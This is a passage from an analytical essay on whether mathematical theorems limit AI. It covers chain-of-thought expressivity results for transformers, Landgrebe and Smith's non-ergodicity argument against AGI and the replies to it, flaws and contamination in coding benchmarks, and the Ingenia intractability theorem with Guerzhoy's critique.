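The 2022 theorem does not cover a model that reads its own earlier output, as Merrill and Sabharwal pointed out. Language models routinely do this. They produce one token, append it to the text and run again. When they write out intermediate steps before the answer, those steps are called a chain of thought. In the ball example, the model can write down the new order after each swap. Each new line depends only on the last line and the next instruction, so producing it takes a small, fixed amount of work. A thousand swaps take a thousand lines, but no single pass becomes harder.

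*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that how much this helps depends on how the number of steps grows with the input length n. The table also includes later, sharper results from Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey.

| Written steps | What a fixed-depth transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n (20 steps for a million tokens) | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
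| About n | All tasks with a fixed, finite number of states, such as tracking the five balls, but nothing that needs much more than n² time |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |
| Unlimited | Everything that a Turing machine can compute |

The proofs show how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine. At each step, the transformer writes down which symbol the machine puts on the tape and which way the head moves. To find the symbol now under the head, it adds up the past moves to get the head's position, finds the last time the head was there, and reads the symbol written then. Attention is well suited to this sort of lookup. Most of these proofs assume an idealised form of attention, but Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2026 result showing that the ordinary form is also enough to imitate any Turing machine.

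Experiments support the theory. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, trained transformers to combine rearrangements of five objects. The models needed only a few layers when they wrote out intermediate steps, but without those steps they needed many layers or failed. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, erased the steps after the model had written them. Small transformers that had solved sequences of every tested length, up to 128 rearrangements, then did no better than chance. Open reasoning models lost between 52 and 82 percentage points of accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems. Shuffling the sentences in the written steps did not reduce accuracy, but shuffling the individual tokens reduced it as much as erasing the steps did.

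None of this contradicts the 2022 theorem. The limit applies to running a model once, so a trained model can get past it without any change to its weights. Within the design the theorem describes, the limit holds in principle, since no training or hardware will remove it. Applying it to language models in general requires assuming that people will only ever let them answer in one pass. That assumption was doubtful even in 2022, when researchers were already asking models to write out their steps. Extending the perceptron theorems in the same way required assuming that nobody would learn to train a second layer.

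### What remains out of reach

Longer chains do not remove every limit. In *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) proved that for any reasonable limit of at least n steps, a transformer cannot solve some problems that it could solve with a slightly higher limit. For example, some problems can be solved in about n^1.01 steps but not in about n. This is a limit in principle, but it is hardly specific to transformers, because Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved a similar theorem about the running time of Turing machines in 1965. The amount of computation may matter more in practice. Merrill and Sabharwal warn that running a large transformer for a polynomial number of steps is probably intractable, even though it would be enough in theory.

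It is harder to show how many steps a particular task needs. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) notes that few such results exist, and cites a 2025 proof that parity, multiplication and finding a median all require a number of steps at least proportional to the length of the input. But the proof covers only transformers in which each attention operation picks out one position. Ordinary attention averages over many positions, which makes it possible to compute parity in one pass. Quoting the result as "transformers need long chains for parity" would repeat the mistake of 1969 by applying a proof about one design to transformers in general.

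Merrill and Sabharwal also suggested, while calling the idea speculative, that any design as easy to run in parallel as the transformer will have similar weaknesses. This would matter because parallel computation makes training on a huge scale affordable. Some support comes from a proof by Merrill and colleagues that several state-space models, which people had hoped would track changes better, are also confined to TC⁰. Older recurrent networks, which read a text one token at a time and update an internal state, can track the five balls with a single layer but are harder to train in parallel. Merrill and colleagues also found that a small change to a state-space model let it track the balls while remaining similarly parallel, though they did not know whether it would work in a large language model. Another option is to run the same transformer layers repeatedly before producing a token. *A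 Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) describes such looped transformers as a way to add sequential steps without writing them out in words.

All these results are about what a model could do with the right weights, and they don't show that training will find those weights. Models still fail on long puzzles even when they have room to work through them step by step. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) studies training on one simple task, following a chain of links, where only the final answer is rewarded. Several procedures earn a high reward, including some that wander inefficiently, so the reward alone does not determine which one the model will learn. The paper proves that training can lead to genuine step-by-step reasoning on this task, but only with the right data.

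## Landgrebe and Smith on why the mind cannot be modelled

The theorems about perceptrons and transformers each apply to one design. Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, argue that, for mathematical reasons, no design can achieve AGI. They make this argument in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2025), a book first published in 2022, and restated it in an October 2026 paper, *Why machines will still not rule the world*. The argument is roughly as follows.

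1. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, namely the human organism in its natural and social surroundings.
2. A computer can only run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models.
3. To reproduce what a system does, a computer therefore needs an adequate model of that system.
4. Mathematics can model complex systems only partially, approximately and for limited purposes.
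5. So no computer can reproduce human intelligence, and AGI is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith's second argument is that an AGI would have to cope with its surroundings, including weather, traffic and other people. These are also complex systems, so it would need adequate models of them as well.

Landgrebe and Smith appear to be claiming a limit in principle. In a passage from their book quoted in *Your Book Review* (2023), they write that nobody can find a solution "for a priori reasons of mathematics", and that better data, hardware or brains would make no difference. They do not object to programs built for particular tasks, which they expect to be very useful.

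### Complex systems and ergodicity

Landgrebe and Smith contrast complex systems with what they call logic systems, whose behaviour explicit equations can capture. A clock is a logic system, and the weather is a complex one. The philosopher Jonathan Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, lists the seven features that the book gives to complex systems:

- Their elements and boundaries change over time.
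- Their elements are of different kinds and interact in different ways.
- Several of the basic forces of physics act in them at once.
- They are non-ergodic.
- A supply of energy keeps them from settling into equilibrium.
- Their interface with their surroundings keeps changing.
- They are chaotic, so a small difference at the start can lead to a large one later.

The 2026 paper relies mainly on the fourth feature. A process is ergodic if the average over one long run equals the average over all possible runs. For a quantity X that varies with time, this means

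lim (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt = E[X] as T → ∞.

The left side is the average over a single run that continues forever, and the right side is the average across all the runs at once. Rolling a fair die is ergodic because one person who rolls it a million times gets about the same average as a million people who each roll it once.

Landgrebe and Smith borrow a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters as an example of a non-ergodic process. In each round, a coin toss multiplies the player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6. The average factor is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, a gain of 5 percent a round. If many people start with 100 dollars each and play two rounds, the four equally likely results are 225, 90, 90 and 36 dollars. The average result is 110.25 dollars, which matches a gain of 5 percent a round, but three players in four have lost money.

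Over a long run, a player wins about as often as they lose. A win and a loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so the typical factor per round is √0.9, or about 0.949, a loss of about 5 percent. After 100 rounds, the average wealth is about 13,000 dollars, but a player with 50 wins and 50 losses has about 50 cents. A few very lucky players account for nearly all of the average.

### From non-ergodic processes to failed learning

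To connect this with machine learning, Landgrebe and Smith use the standard theory of how programs learn from examples. Training makes a program f fit n examples by reducing its average error on them,

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where ℓ measures how far the program's answer to the input xᵢ is from the right answer yᵢ. What its users care about is the expected error on new cases. The first is a good estimate of the second only if the new cases come from the same statistical source as the examples, which is called the training distribution. When the source of the new cases differs, researchers speak of distribution shift.

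Landgrebe and Smith argue that human intelligence and its surroundings are non-ergodic, so the cases a program handles in use will always follow a different distribution from its training examples. They conclude that low error in training does not guarantee low error in use.

The gamble is non-ergodic but still learnable, so non-ergodicity alone doesn't make a system unlearnable. The coin and the two factors never change, and a program that watched enough rounds could estimate them and then calculate the chance of any future result. Landgrebe and Smith rightly warn that this simple example doesn't generalise to real complex systems, but then something other than non-ergodicity must make those systems hard to learn.

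Their formal definition of ergodicity leads to the same conclusion. It covers systems whose probability distribution over states doesn't change over time. If such a system is non-ergodic, one run may explore only part of what is possible, and a program trained on that run may be unprepared for another. This is a real difficulty, but the mathematician George Birkhoff proved in 1931 that the averages along almost every run of such a system still settle to fixed values, so a run's past remains a good guide to its own long-run averages.

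Landgrebe and Smith also call processes non-ergodic if their averages never settle. Training data from such processes can mislead. Languages change, people learn new skills, and nobody in 2019 had data on how people would behave in 2020. But this argument needs only the premise that the world changes, not the mathematics of ergodicity.

It also doesn't establish that learning programs must fail. The standard theory doesn't guarantee success when the distribution shifts, but people cope with many changes without a guarantee. How much a shift matters depends on what stays the same. A self-driving car trained in Arizona may do well in Nevada and badly in snow, and a program that has learned the rule for addition can add numbers that weren't in its training data. Whether present systems learn rules that carry over to unfamiliar tasks has to be tested by experiment.

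### Rapaport's reply

William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at Smith's university, replied to the first edition in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023). He distinguishes two readings of the fourth premise. The "Epistemic Cannot" means that nobody currently knows a mathematical method for modelling complex systems, while the "Logical Cannot" means that no such method can exist. He argues that Landgrebe and Smith need the second reading but support only the first.

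His best evidence is the book's wording. Landgrebe and Smith write that complex systems do not meet the conditions for "any known type of mathematical model", and that nobody can model the central nervous system with "any existing form of mathematics". The words "known" and "existing" limit the premise to the mathematics of 2022, but the conclusion that AGI is impossible has no such limit.

The book's example of mathematical impossibility is Turing's theorem that no program can always tell whether a computation will stop. Turing's proof covers even programs that nobody has thought of yet. Rapaport points out that Landgrebe and Smith have no proof of this kind. He also doubts that they considered everything that already exists, since the book mentions three types of computable logic and he easily names three more.

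In their book, Landgrebe and Smith accept that mathematicians will discover new types of model, but say that leaders in the field have ruled out the kind of revolution needed to model the mind. University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (2022) reports Smith as saying that this revolution would have to be more important than the invention of calculus, and that he and Landgrebe do not expect it.

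Rapaport calls this an appeal to the authority of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. He asks whether physicists before Newton and Leibniz could have argued the same way against the calculus. His objection seems right, because the size of the advance needed is a reason not to expect it soon but doesn't prove that it will never come.

The 2026 paper partly fills the gap. Landgrebe and Smith write that they do not think the human mind can create mathematics that models complex systems as a whole, either unaided or with the training methods that produce large language models. This covers future as well as present mathematics, but they state it as an opinion. It is also a claim about what people can discover, so even if true, it supports only a practical limit.

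Rapaport's other main objection is that Landgrebe and Smith demand perfection. For self-driving cars, they require the sort of reliability that a mathematical proof provides. People don't drive that reliably, and a self-driving car would be worth having if it caused fewer serious accidents than human drivers do. Landgrebe and Smith also predict that machines will fail to understand a pun or an urgent cry for help, but people sometimes fail at both. Rapaport argues that to match human intelligence, a system only has to come within the range of human ability.

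Landgrebe and Smith deny that perfection plays any part in their argument. They say that nobody has any idea how to emulate intelligence at any level of exactness. They have a point, because the book asks only for "adequate" models, which Simon takes to mean models that predict accurately enough for the task at hand. But "nobody has any idea" is another instance of the Epistemic Cannot, and without a demand for perfection it is less clear why a partial model would never be adequate. In *Why machines do not understand*, Landgrebe and Smith (2023) compare the best emulation of the mind that a computer could achieve to a weather forecast, which partially emulates the weather. A forecasting program predicts tomorrow's weather far better than any person could unaided.

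The third premise is also doubtful, because a program can match what a person does without being a model of that person. Rapaport distinguishes emulation, which follows much the same procedure as the original, from simulation, which only has to produce the same results. DeepMind built AlphaZero without modelling a grandmaster's brain. Rapaport quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin: "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly." He compares Landgrebe and Smith to someone who thinks that the only way to the moon is by ladder, and that no ladder is long enough.

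Simon makes a similar distinction with hurricanes. Perhaps nobody can model a particular hurricane well enough to predict to the minute when it will reach land, but meteorologists can still build models that behave as hurricanes generally do. Chaos makes it hard to copy one person's future behaviour exactly, which matters to people who hope to live on as software. An AGI, however, would only have to be another thing with human-level intelligence.

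### Why can a brain cope?

Landgrebe and Smith hold that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and they call this ability intelligence. They are also strict materialists who believe that the brain is a physical system, which makes their statistical argument hard to sustain. A brain can learn only from the past, through its owner's experience and the evolution of the species. If examples from the past could never prepare a system for a changing world, people could not cope with it either.

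"Without any preparation" is surely too strong. An adult who handles a strange situation well draws on decades of experience and whatever evolution built in. If the brain has a way of using that past in new circumstances, the question is whether a computer could do the same.

Penrose would answer that the brain does something no program can do. Landgrebe and Smith do not give this answer, and they say explicitly that they do not claim the dynamics of complex systems are uncomputable once people know them. Their remaining option is that the brain's method is computable but nobody will ever find it. That may be true, but a non-ergodic environment gives no reason to think so, since evolution produced the method in such an environment.

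Simon doubts that people cope as well as the argument assumes. Individuals don't really cope with hurricanes or stock market crashes, and their best tools for dealing with hurricanes are arguably computer models. If people cope by using flawed approximations, a machine may use them too. If such approximations aren't enough, then people don't cope, and human-level intelligence doesn't require coping. Rapaport adds that leaving things out may even be necessary, because a mind that attended to every detail of its surroundings would be too overwhelmed to act.

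A defender of the book could reply that people succeed because their brains are complex systems, which a computer is not. Simon answers that computers can run complex systems. In the Game of Life, for example, simple rules turn the cells of a grid on and off according to their neighbours, and the resulting patterns can be very hard to predict. Training a neural network can also be non-ergodic, because it may get stuck at different weights depending on where it starts. Landgrebe and Smith maintain that such programs imitate only some of the output of complex systems. Even if they are right, they would still have to show that what the programs leave out is essential to intelligence.

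### The Church–Turing–Deutsch principle

Some critics go further and argue that physics guarantees that a computer could match the brain. They rely on what is now usually called the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, which the physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985. While the original Church–Turing thesis is about what anyone can compute by following a step-by-step method, Deutsch's principle holds that a universal computer working by finite means can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. An ordinary Turing machine cannot do this for quantum systems in Deutsch's strict sense, so he described a universal quantum computer that could.

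Landgrebe and Smith set out the argument in three steps:

1. The brain is a finite physical system.
2. Its state changes according to physical laws. In quantum mechanics, the state of an isolated system after a time t is the initial state transformed by U(t) = e^(−iHt/ħ), where ħ is a constant of nature and H, the Hamiltonian, represents the system's total energy.
3. By Deutsch's principle, a universal quantum computer can simulate this change, so nothing in principle prevents a computer from simulating a brain.

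They give three answers. One is that the principle is a conjecture about physics, not a theorem, and that physics offers only very incomplete models of nature. This is a fair warning against treating the principle as proof that AGI is possible. But the lack of a proof is not enough to show that AGI is impossible. That claim needs a reason to think the principle is false, which Penrose tried to give.

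Landgrebe and Smith also answer that a simulation needs the Hamiltonian and the initial state. For a brain, that means the quantum state of roughly 10^26 interacting particles, plus the surroundings they constantly exchange energy and information with. Nobody can measure this, and it is hard to imagine how anyone ever could. This is a very strong objection to copying a particular brain particle by particle, but it doesn't apply to other ways of building an intelligent system, such as training one.

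Landgrebe and Smith also concede that simulability in principle is compatible with their claim, which is that people cannot obtain the models in practice. When they discuss the universal approximation theorem, they likewise accept that a network could represent a suitable function, but not that training would find it. On this account a suitable program may exist, and the impossibility they called "a priori" in the book has become a practical limit.

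Their remaining answer is that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one run of a non-ergodic system and couldn't predict an open environment. This is the weakest of their three answers, because a person is also one run of a non-ergodic system and can't predict an open environment either. If an exact simulation received the same kinds of input as a living brain and responded as the brain's owner would, it would perform mental tasks as well as that person does.

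### The case against benchmarks

Landgrebe and Smith argue that the rising benchmark scores often cited by people who expect AGI are unreliable. Their main example is SWE-bench, which gives a program real problems from open-source software and tests its repairs. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 of these problems that software engineers checked. In February 2026, when the best score had reached 80.9 percent, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it would no longer report results on this set.

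OpenAI audited 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4 percent of them. Some tests required details that the problem description never mentioned, such as a particular name for a new function. Others checked for repairs that the description didn't ask for. These faults mostly make a program look worse than it is, because the tests reject correct work. They affect about 82 of the 500 problems, so a program that solved every sound problem and none of the faulty ones would score about 84 percent.

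OpenAI also found contamination, meaning that test questions or answers had been in the training data. This makes programs look better than they are. Every model it examined could recall the original repair or exact details of the description for at least some problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and in one case it recalled from the software's release notes a requirement that the task did not state. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that the benchmark overstated ability. The evidence of contamination supports them, but the 59.4 percent figure mostly suggests that the benchmark understated ability.

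Landgrebe and Smith next cite SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark designed to reduce contamination. Leading models scored roughly 23 percent when it came out, while comparable models scored over 70 percent on SWE-bench Verified. They sensibly caution that part of the gap comes from the new tasks being longer and harder. They describe the benchmark as built from private commercial code, but it also has a public part with 731 tasks, on which OpenAI reports an early score of 23.3 percent.

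The paper omits later results on those 731 tasks. The best score rose to 80.3 percent within eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026. OpenAI also estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken, and it withdrew its recommendation to use the benchmark. Some tests were too strict, but others were so lenient that incomplete repairs passed.

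These figures make the 80.3 percent suspect, because at least ten points of it must come from broken tasks. But broken tasks cannot account for the whole rise, because even if the best model passed all of them, it must also have passed about 70 percent of the sound ones. Contamination may have helped, since the tasks are public, but OpenAI found fewer and milder cases of it than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model could recall a complete repair. The low first scores were therefore poor evidence of a lasting inability.

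Some of the paper's other evidence is more convincing. Deng and colleagues hid a wrong option in multiple-choice questions and found that some commercial models could guess it, which is hard to explain unless the models had been trained on the questions. Singh and colleagues studied Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between answers from two anonymous models, and found that some companies had privately tested many versions and published only the best result. Landgrebe and Smith connect such cases with Goodhart's law, usually stated as the rule that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

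Landgrebe and Smith concede that none of this proves their thesis that no machine will ever achieve AGI, since a faulty benchmark shows only that one test is flawed. They also accept that models make smaller but measurable progress on tests that resist contamination.

Landgrebe and Smith predict that if researchers test programs on constantly renewed material that was not available in training and that developers cannot optimise for, the results will indicate that machines will not become intelligent. Their reason is that programs cannot cope with text sequences absent from their training material. Taken literally, that reason is already false, because almost any prompt of a few paragraphs is a new sequence, and language models answer many such prompts well. In the 2025 translation contest, for example, machines often beat the human translator on recent texts.

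Landgrebe and Smith presumably mean material of an unfamiliar kind, and testing computers on that is a fairer challenge. But they don't specify how unfamiliar it must be, what score would count as coping, or by when the evidence is due. Without those details, they could dismiss any success by saying the test was not new enough.

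## The Ingenia theorem on learning human-level intelligence

Landgrebe and Smith were left with a practical limit that they had not proved. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, by van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), offered a proof. They accept, at least for the sake of argument, that human thinking is a form of computation, so a program with human-level intelligence exists in the abstract. They claim that nobody can find such a program by machine learning, because the search would take far too long. They call this result the Ingenia theorem, after an imaginary engineer.

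### Intractable problems and reductions

Suppose a host wants to know whether any k people on a guest list could share a table without any two of them having quarrelled. A list of n people contains 2ⁿ possible groups, so each extra name doubles the number of groups to check. A computer that checks a billion groups a second would need about 13 days for 50 people and about 40 trillion years for 100.

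Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time. A method that takes n³ steps, for example, needs only a million steps for 100 people. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for the host's problem, although a proposed group is easy to check. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution to a "yes" case in polynomial time. The host's problem is NP-hard, which means that a polynomial-time method for it would provide one for every problem in NP. Most experts believe that no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time method, but nobody has proved this conjecture, known as P ≠ NP.

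Researchers usually prove that a problem is hard by a reduction, which shows that a fast method for solving it would also solve another problem they already know is hard. One example is the problem of finding k people who are all friends with one another. Given the host's list, we can draw a line between every two people who have not quarrelled and treat the lines as friendships. If Ann has quarrelled with Ben, Ben has quarrelled with Cal, and Dee has quarrelled with nobody, then Ann, Cal and Dee all have lines to one another, and they are the largest group the host can seat. Drawing the lines is quick, so a fast method for finding groups of friends would also solve the host's problem quickly. Since the host's problem is hard, finding groups of friends must be hard too.

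### Dr Ingenia's task

Dr Ingenia wants to build human-level AI by machine learning, and works under much better conditions than any real engineer. The data are examples of what people do in various situations, without errors or bias. Dr Ingenia can also use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet, at no cost. Van Rooij and colleagues call the task AI-by-Learning. Given a number K and a way of drawing samples from a distribution D, Dr Ingenia must find a program L_A, no longer than K, for an algorithm A. With probability at least δ(n), this algorithm must satisfy

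Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n), where s is drawn from D_n.

The symbols have these meanings:

- s is a situation, written as a string of n binary digits, so n measures how complex the situations can be.
- D is the distribution of pairs (s, b), where b is something that a person might do in situation s. D_n is the version for situations of length n.
- A(s) is what the algorithm does in situation s.
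- B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s contains those that people might show in situation s. The fraction |B_s|/|B| is therefore the chance that a behaviour picked at random is human-like.
- ε(n) is the margin by which the algorithm has to beat chance.
- δ(n) is the probability with which the learning has to succeed, since it depends on which samples Dr Ingenia happens to draw.
- K is the memory available for the program. The programming language must be able to express at least simple neural networks, logical circuits or something equivalent to finite-state machines.

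The functions ε and δ can be very small, but they must be at least 1/n^d for some fixed d once n is large enough. Suppose there are four possible behaviours and people would show only one of them, so a random choice would be human-like 25 percent of the time. With n = 1,000 and d = 2, the algorithm would have to be human-like only 25.0001 percent of the time, and the learning would have to succeed only once in a million attempts. Van Rooij and colleagues deliberately set the standard this low, because if meeting it is intractable, imitating people more closely is too.

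They also allow every candidate program to run in polynomial time. This fits the common assumption that human thinking has to work within realistic limits on time and other resources, which *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* calls the Tractable Cognition thesis. Any difficulty must then lie in finding the program rather than in running it.

### The reduction from Perfect-vs-Chance

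To prove that AI-by-Learning is hard, van Rooij and colleagues use a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Each sample consists of a string x of n binary digits and a single digit y, which is the right answer for x. There is a guarantee that one of two cases holds:

1. Some efficient program of size at most k always gives the right answer.
2. No program of size at most k, efficient or not, is right with a probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−c)), where c is a fixed number between 0 and 1.

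The problem is to determine which case holds. In the second case, no program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. If n is 10,000 and c is 1/2, for example, the margin is about 10^-30. Telling the cases apart is hard because the samples give no indication of where to look for the perfect program, and the number of possible programs grows exponentially with k. Van Rooij and colleagues derive the hardness of this problem from Hirahara's (2022) proof, in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, that learning efficient programs is NP-hard.

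Now suppose that some method M solves AI-by-Learning in polynomial time. Then a computer could solve Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

1. Treat each x as a situation and each y as a behaviour, and set K equal to k.
2. Run M on samples to get an algorithm A.
3. Test A on new samples and count how often it is right.
4. Repeat this many times and keep the best algorithm.
5. If the best algorithm is clearly better than chance, answer that the first case holds. Otherwise answer that the second case holds.

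In the first case a good program exists, so at least one of the runs of M will almost certainly find a program that beats chance. In the second case no such program exists. The whole procedure takes polynomial time, so it would solve an intractable problem quickly. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that M cannot exist.

The proof depends on the limit on the program's size. Hirahara places his result between two kinds of learning. In one, the learned program must have the same form as the rule behind the examples, and in the other it can have any form. Engineers work closer to the second kind, because they can use a network far larger than the smallest program that would work, which gives them some freedom that the hardness result does not cover.

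### Systems that are "at best decoys"

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". They say any systems people build in the next few decades or so will be "at best decoys", which may look human but will behave differently from people in an enormous number of situations. They say the same of systems for a single broad ability, such as language, reasoning or perception. They argue that building the abilities separately would not help, because a fast way to build and combine them would be a fast way to build the whole system.

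Van Rooij and colleagues use the theorem to reject the claim that AGI is inevitable, since success is guaranteed only if somebody has a tractable method. They also want to protect psychology, because they think some researchers get a distorted picture of human thought by treating AI systems as models of the mind or using them in place of human participants. They still want psychologists to use ideas from computer science to state and test theories.

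They expect rigorous tests to show that every apparently human-like system is not in fact human-like, and write that anyone who finds their own AI very human-like has not tested it critically enough. This prediction is hard to refute because its defenders can attribute any success to careless testing.

They also say that existing systems fail the theorem's low standard, a claim that is easier to check. It is hard to believe for written conversation. Hardly any random strings of letters are things a person might write, but most of a current language model's output is. In Jones and Bergen's test, interrogators picked GPT-4.5 with a persona as the human more often than they picked the real human. A defender can reply that the theorem is about what happens as n grows, so success at present sizes does not contradict it. For the same reason, the theorem does not imply that systems fail at present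 sizes.

### Guerzhoy's objection

Michael Guerzhoy (2024), a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that van Rooij and colleagues' proof is about a different problem from the one in their headline claim, because the meaning of D changes. When they introduce the task, D is the distribution of human behaviour, but in the reduction it can be any distribution from which a computer can draw samples in polynomial time.

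The proof assumes a method M that learns human behaviour, then runs it on samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, which may have nothing to do with people. M might learn human behaviour well but fail on those samples. Then the procedure would not solve Perfect-vs-Chance, and there would be no contradiction.

The appendix to the 2024 paper avoids this problem by requiring M to work for every distribution. Guerzhoy accepts that the proof can then be valid, but it shows only that no method can learn every function that a computer can calculate efficiently. Computer scientists had accepted this since the 1980s. Encryption relies on something similar. A good cipher is quick to compute, but nobody without the key can learn to predict its output from examples.

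Human behaviour is highly structured. People who play chess mostly make legal moves, and photographs of the world have a regular structure too. The theorem's conditions, however, would also allow a distribution in which people answer every question with meaningless strings. Guerzhoy notes that van Rooij and colleagues made the problem easier in some ways, such as giving Dr Ingenia perfect data. But they have not ruled out making it harder in others, so their result is not the lower bound on the real difficulty that they say it is.

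Guerzhoy also shows that the same argument would rule out something computers have already learned to do. ImageNet is a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. If each photograph is a "situation" and its label a "behaviour", the proof works exactly as before, so learning to classify the photographs should be intractable. But in 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a neural network that classified them well.

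Guerzhoy also gives a much simpler example, learning whether the average brightness of an image is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. The argument would apply to this task just as well, yet the task is certainly tractable. The example answers the possible objection that classifying ImageNet really is intractable and that success at it was luck.

### Worst-case difficulty and actual difficulty

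NP-hardness describes the worst case. If P ≠ NP, every fast method for an NP-hard problem fails on some inputs, but it may do well on many others. The host's problem is NP-hard in general, but it is easy if people have quarrelled only with their neighbours on the list. The host can then seat every other person, even with a thousand names.

Guerzhoy gives the example of the satisfiability problem (SAT), which is to decide whether statements can be marked true or false so that a list of conditions is met. Each condition specifies a truth value for each of several statements, and at least one of them must have its specified value. SAT is NP-hard in general but easy if no condition mentions more than two statements, so showing that a particular case is hard requires examining that case. Van Rooij and colleagues would similarly have to show that human behaviour is one of the hard things to learn.

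This kind of result about learning is difficult to prove. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) explains that learning from samples is by nature about average cases, while NP-hardness is about worst cases, so it is hard to use NP-hardness to show that a learning problem is hard.

This does not make complexity theory irrelevant, although the forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* claims that it gives no practical bounds on what AI or people can do. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, argues that AI and other advances in computing have brought most of the benefits people would expect if P equalled NP, but that codes remain unbreakable. Cryptographers design codes so that nobody can find a pattern to exploit. Nobody designed human behaviour that way, and people routinely learn it from one another.

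### Inductive bias

Examples alone are not enough for a learner to predict new cases. Suppose an unknown rule assigns 0 or 1 to each of the eight strings of three binary digits, and a program has the answers for five of them. Those answers fit 2³ = 8 possible rules, since each of the other three strings could be assigned 0 or 1. If these rules are equally likely, no method will predict the remaining answers correctly more than half the time on average. The "no free lunch" theorems extend this to learning in general, showing that all methods do equally well when averaged over every possible function.

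A learner can therefore beat chance only if it favours some rules over others and the world tends to fit that preference, which is called its inductive bias. The 2012 ImageNet network, for example, was convolutional, meaning that it applied the same small detectors to every part of a picture. What it learned about a dog's ear in one corner also helped it recognise an ear in another. This bias suits photographs, but it would not help if the pixels were in a random order.

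*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) concludes that no system can learn well independently of the distribution of tasks. This seems right, but it is just as true of people, and a machine only has to match people.

A method with the right bias could therefore learn human behaviour even if it failed on most other distributions. Children seem to use a method like this. They start with a brain that evolution has shaped, and within a few years they behave much like the people around them. Van Rooij and colleagues grant that cognition is computation, count learning as part of cognition, and let Dr Ingenia use any learning method, which would include whatever method children use. So if the theorem applied to human behaviour, children could not learn that behaviour either.

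A defender of the theorem could answer that evolution did the hard part, and that engineers don't have what it produced. That is a serious reason to doubt that engineers will succeed soon. But it is about how hard it is to find the right learning method, and the theorem assumes that Dr Ingenia already has every method.

Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, makes a related argument about evolution. If physical processes produced human beings, and producing them is an intractable problem, then either P equals NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. It is simpler to suppose that the problem was tractable. The comparison is loose, however, because evolution did not work by copying samples of human behaviour, and it had billions of years.

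### Could the proof be repaired?

Guerzhoy's objection shows only that van Rooij and colleagues have not proved that learning human-level intelligence is intractable. He acknowledges that he has not shown it to be tractable, and he allows that people may never find a suitable inductive bias.

To repair the proof, somebody would first need a mathematical definition of human behaviour precise enough to prove things about. They would then have to show that this behaviour is hard to learn even for a system whose bias suits it. Guerzhoy thinks such a proof is conceivable but sees fundamental barriers to it.

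Another approach would be to find some part of human behaviour that no machine could learn. People can carry out many algorithms with pen and paper, including encryption with a one-time pad, which combines a message with secret random digits. If the training data leave out the digits, no machine can learn to predict the result, but no other person could either, so this would not distinguish people from machines. If the data include the intermediate steps, the task may become much easier.

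Van Rooij and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply to Guerzhoy or a repaired proof. His critique appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the theorem. A 2024 report in *Neerlandistiek* on an earlier talk by van Rooij states the result more carefully, saying that learning a model of human cognition from examples is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". An inductive bias is, in effect, an additional assumption, so this version leaves open whether a learner with a suitable bias could succeed. The abstract of the 2024 paper on the theorem does not include this condition.

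### "Within the foreseeable future"

Van Rooij and Guest (2026), in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, repeat the claim for psychologists. They write that AI systems cannot realistically scale to human cognition "within the foreseeable future", and that the sun will die out before machine learning creates AGI. These are very different periods, and the theorem does not establish either.

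If the theorem did apply to human behaviour, it would set a practical limit with no obvious end date, and "foreseeable" would be an oddly weak word for it. The theorem covers future learning methods as well as present ones, and faster computers would hardly help. When each extra digit doubles the work, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more digits in the same time.

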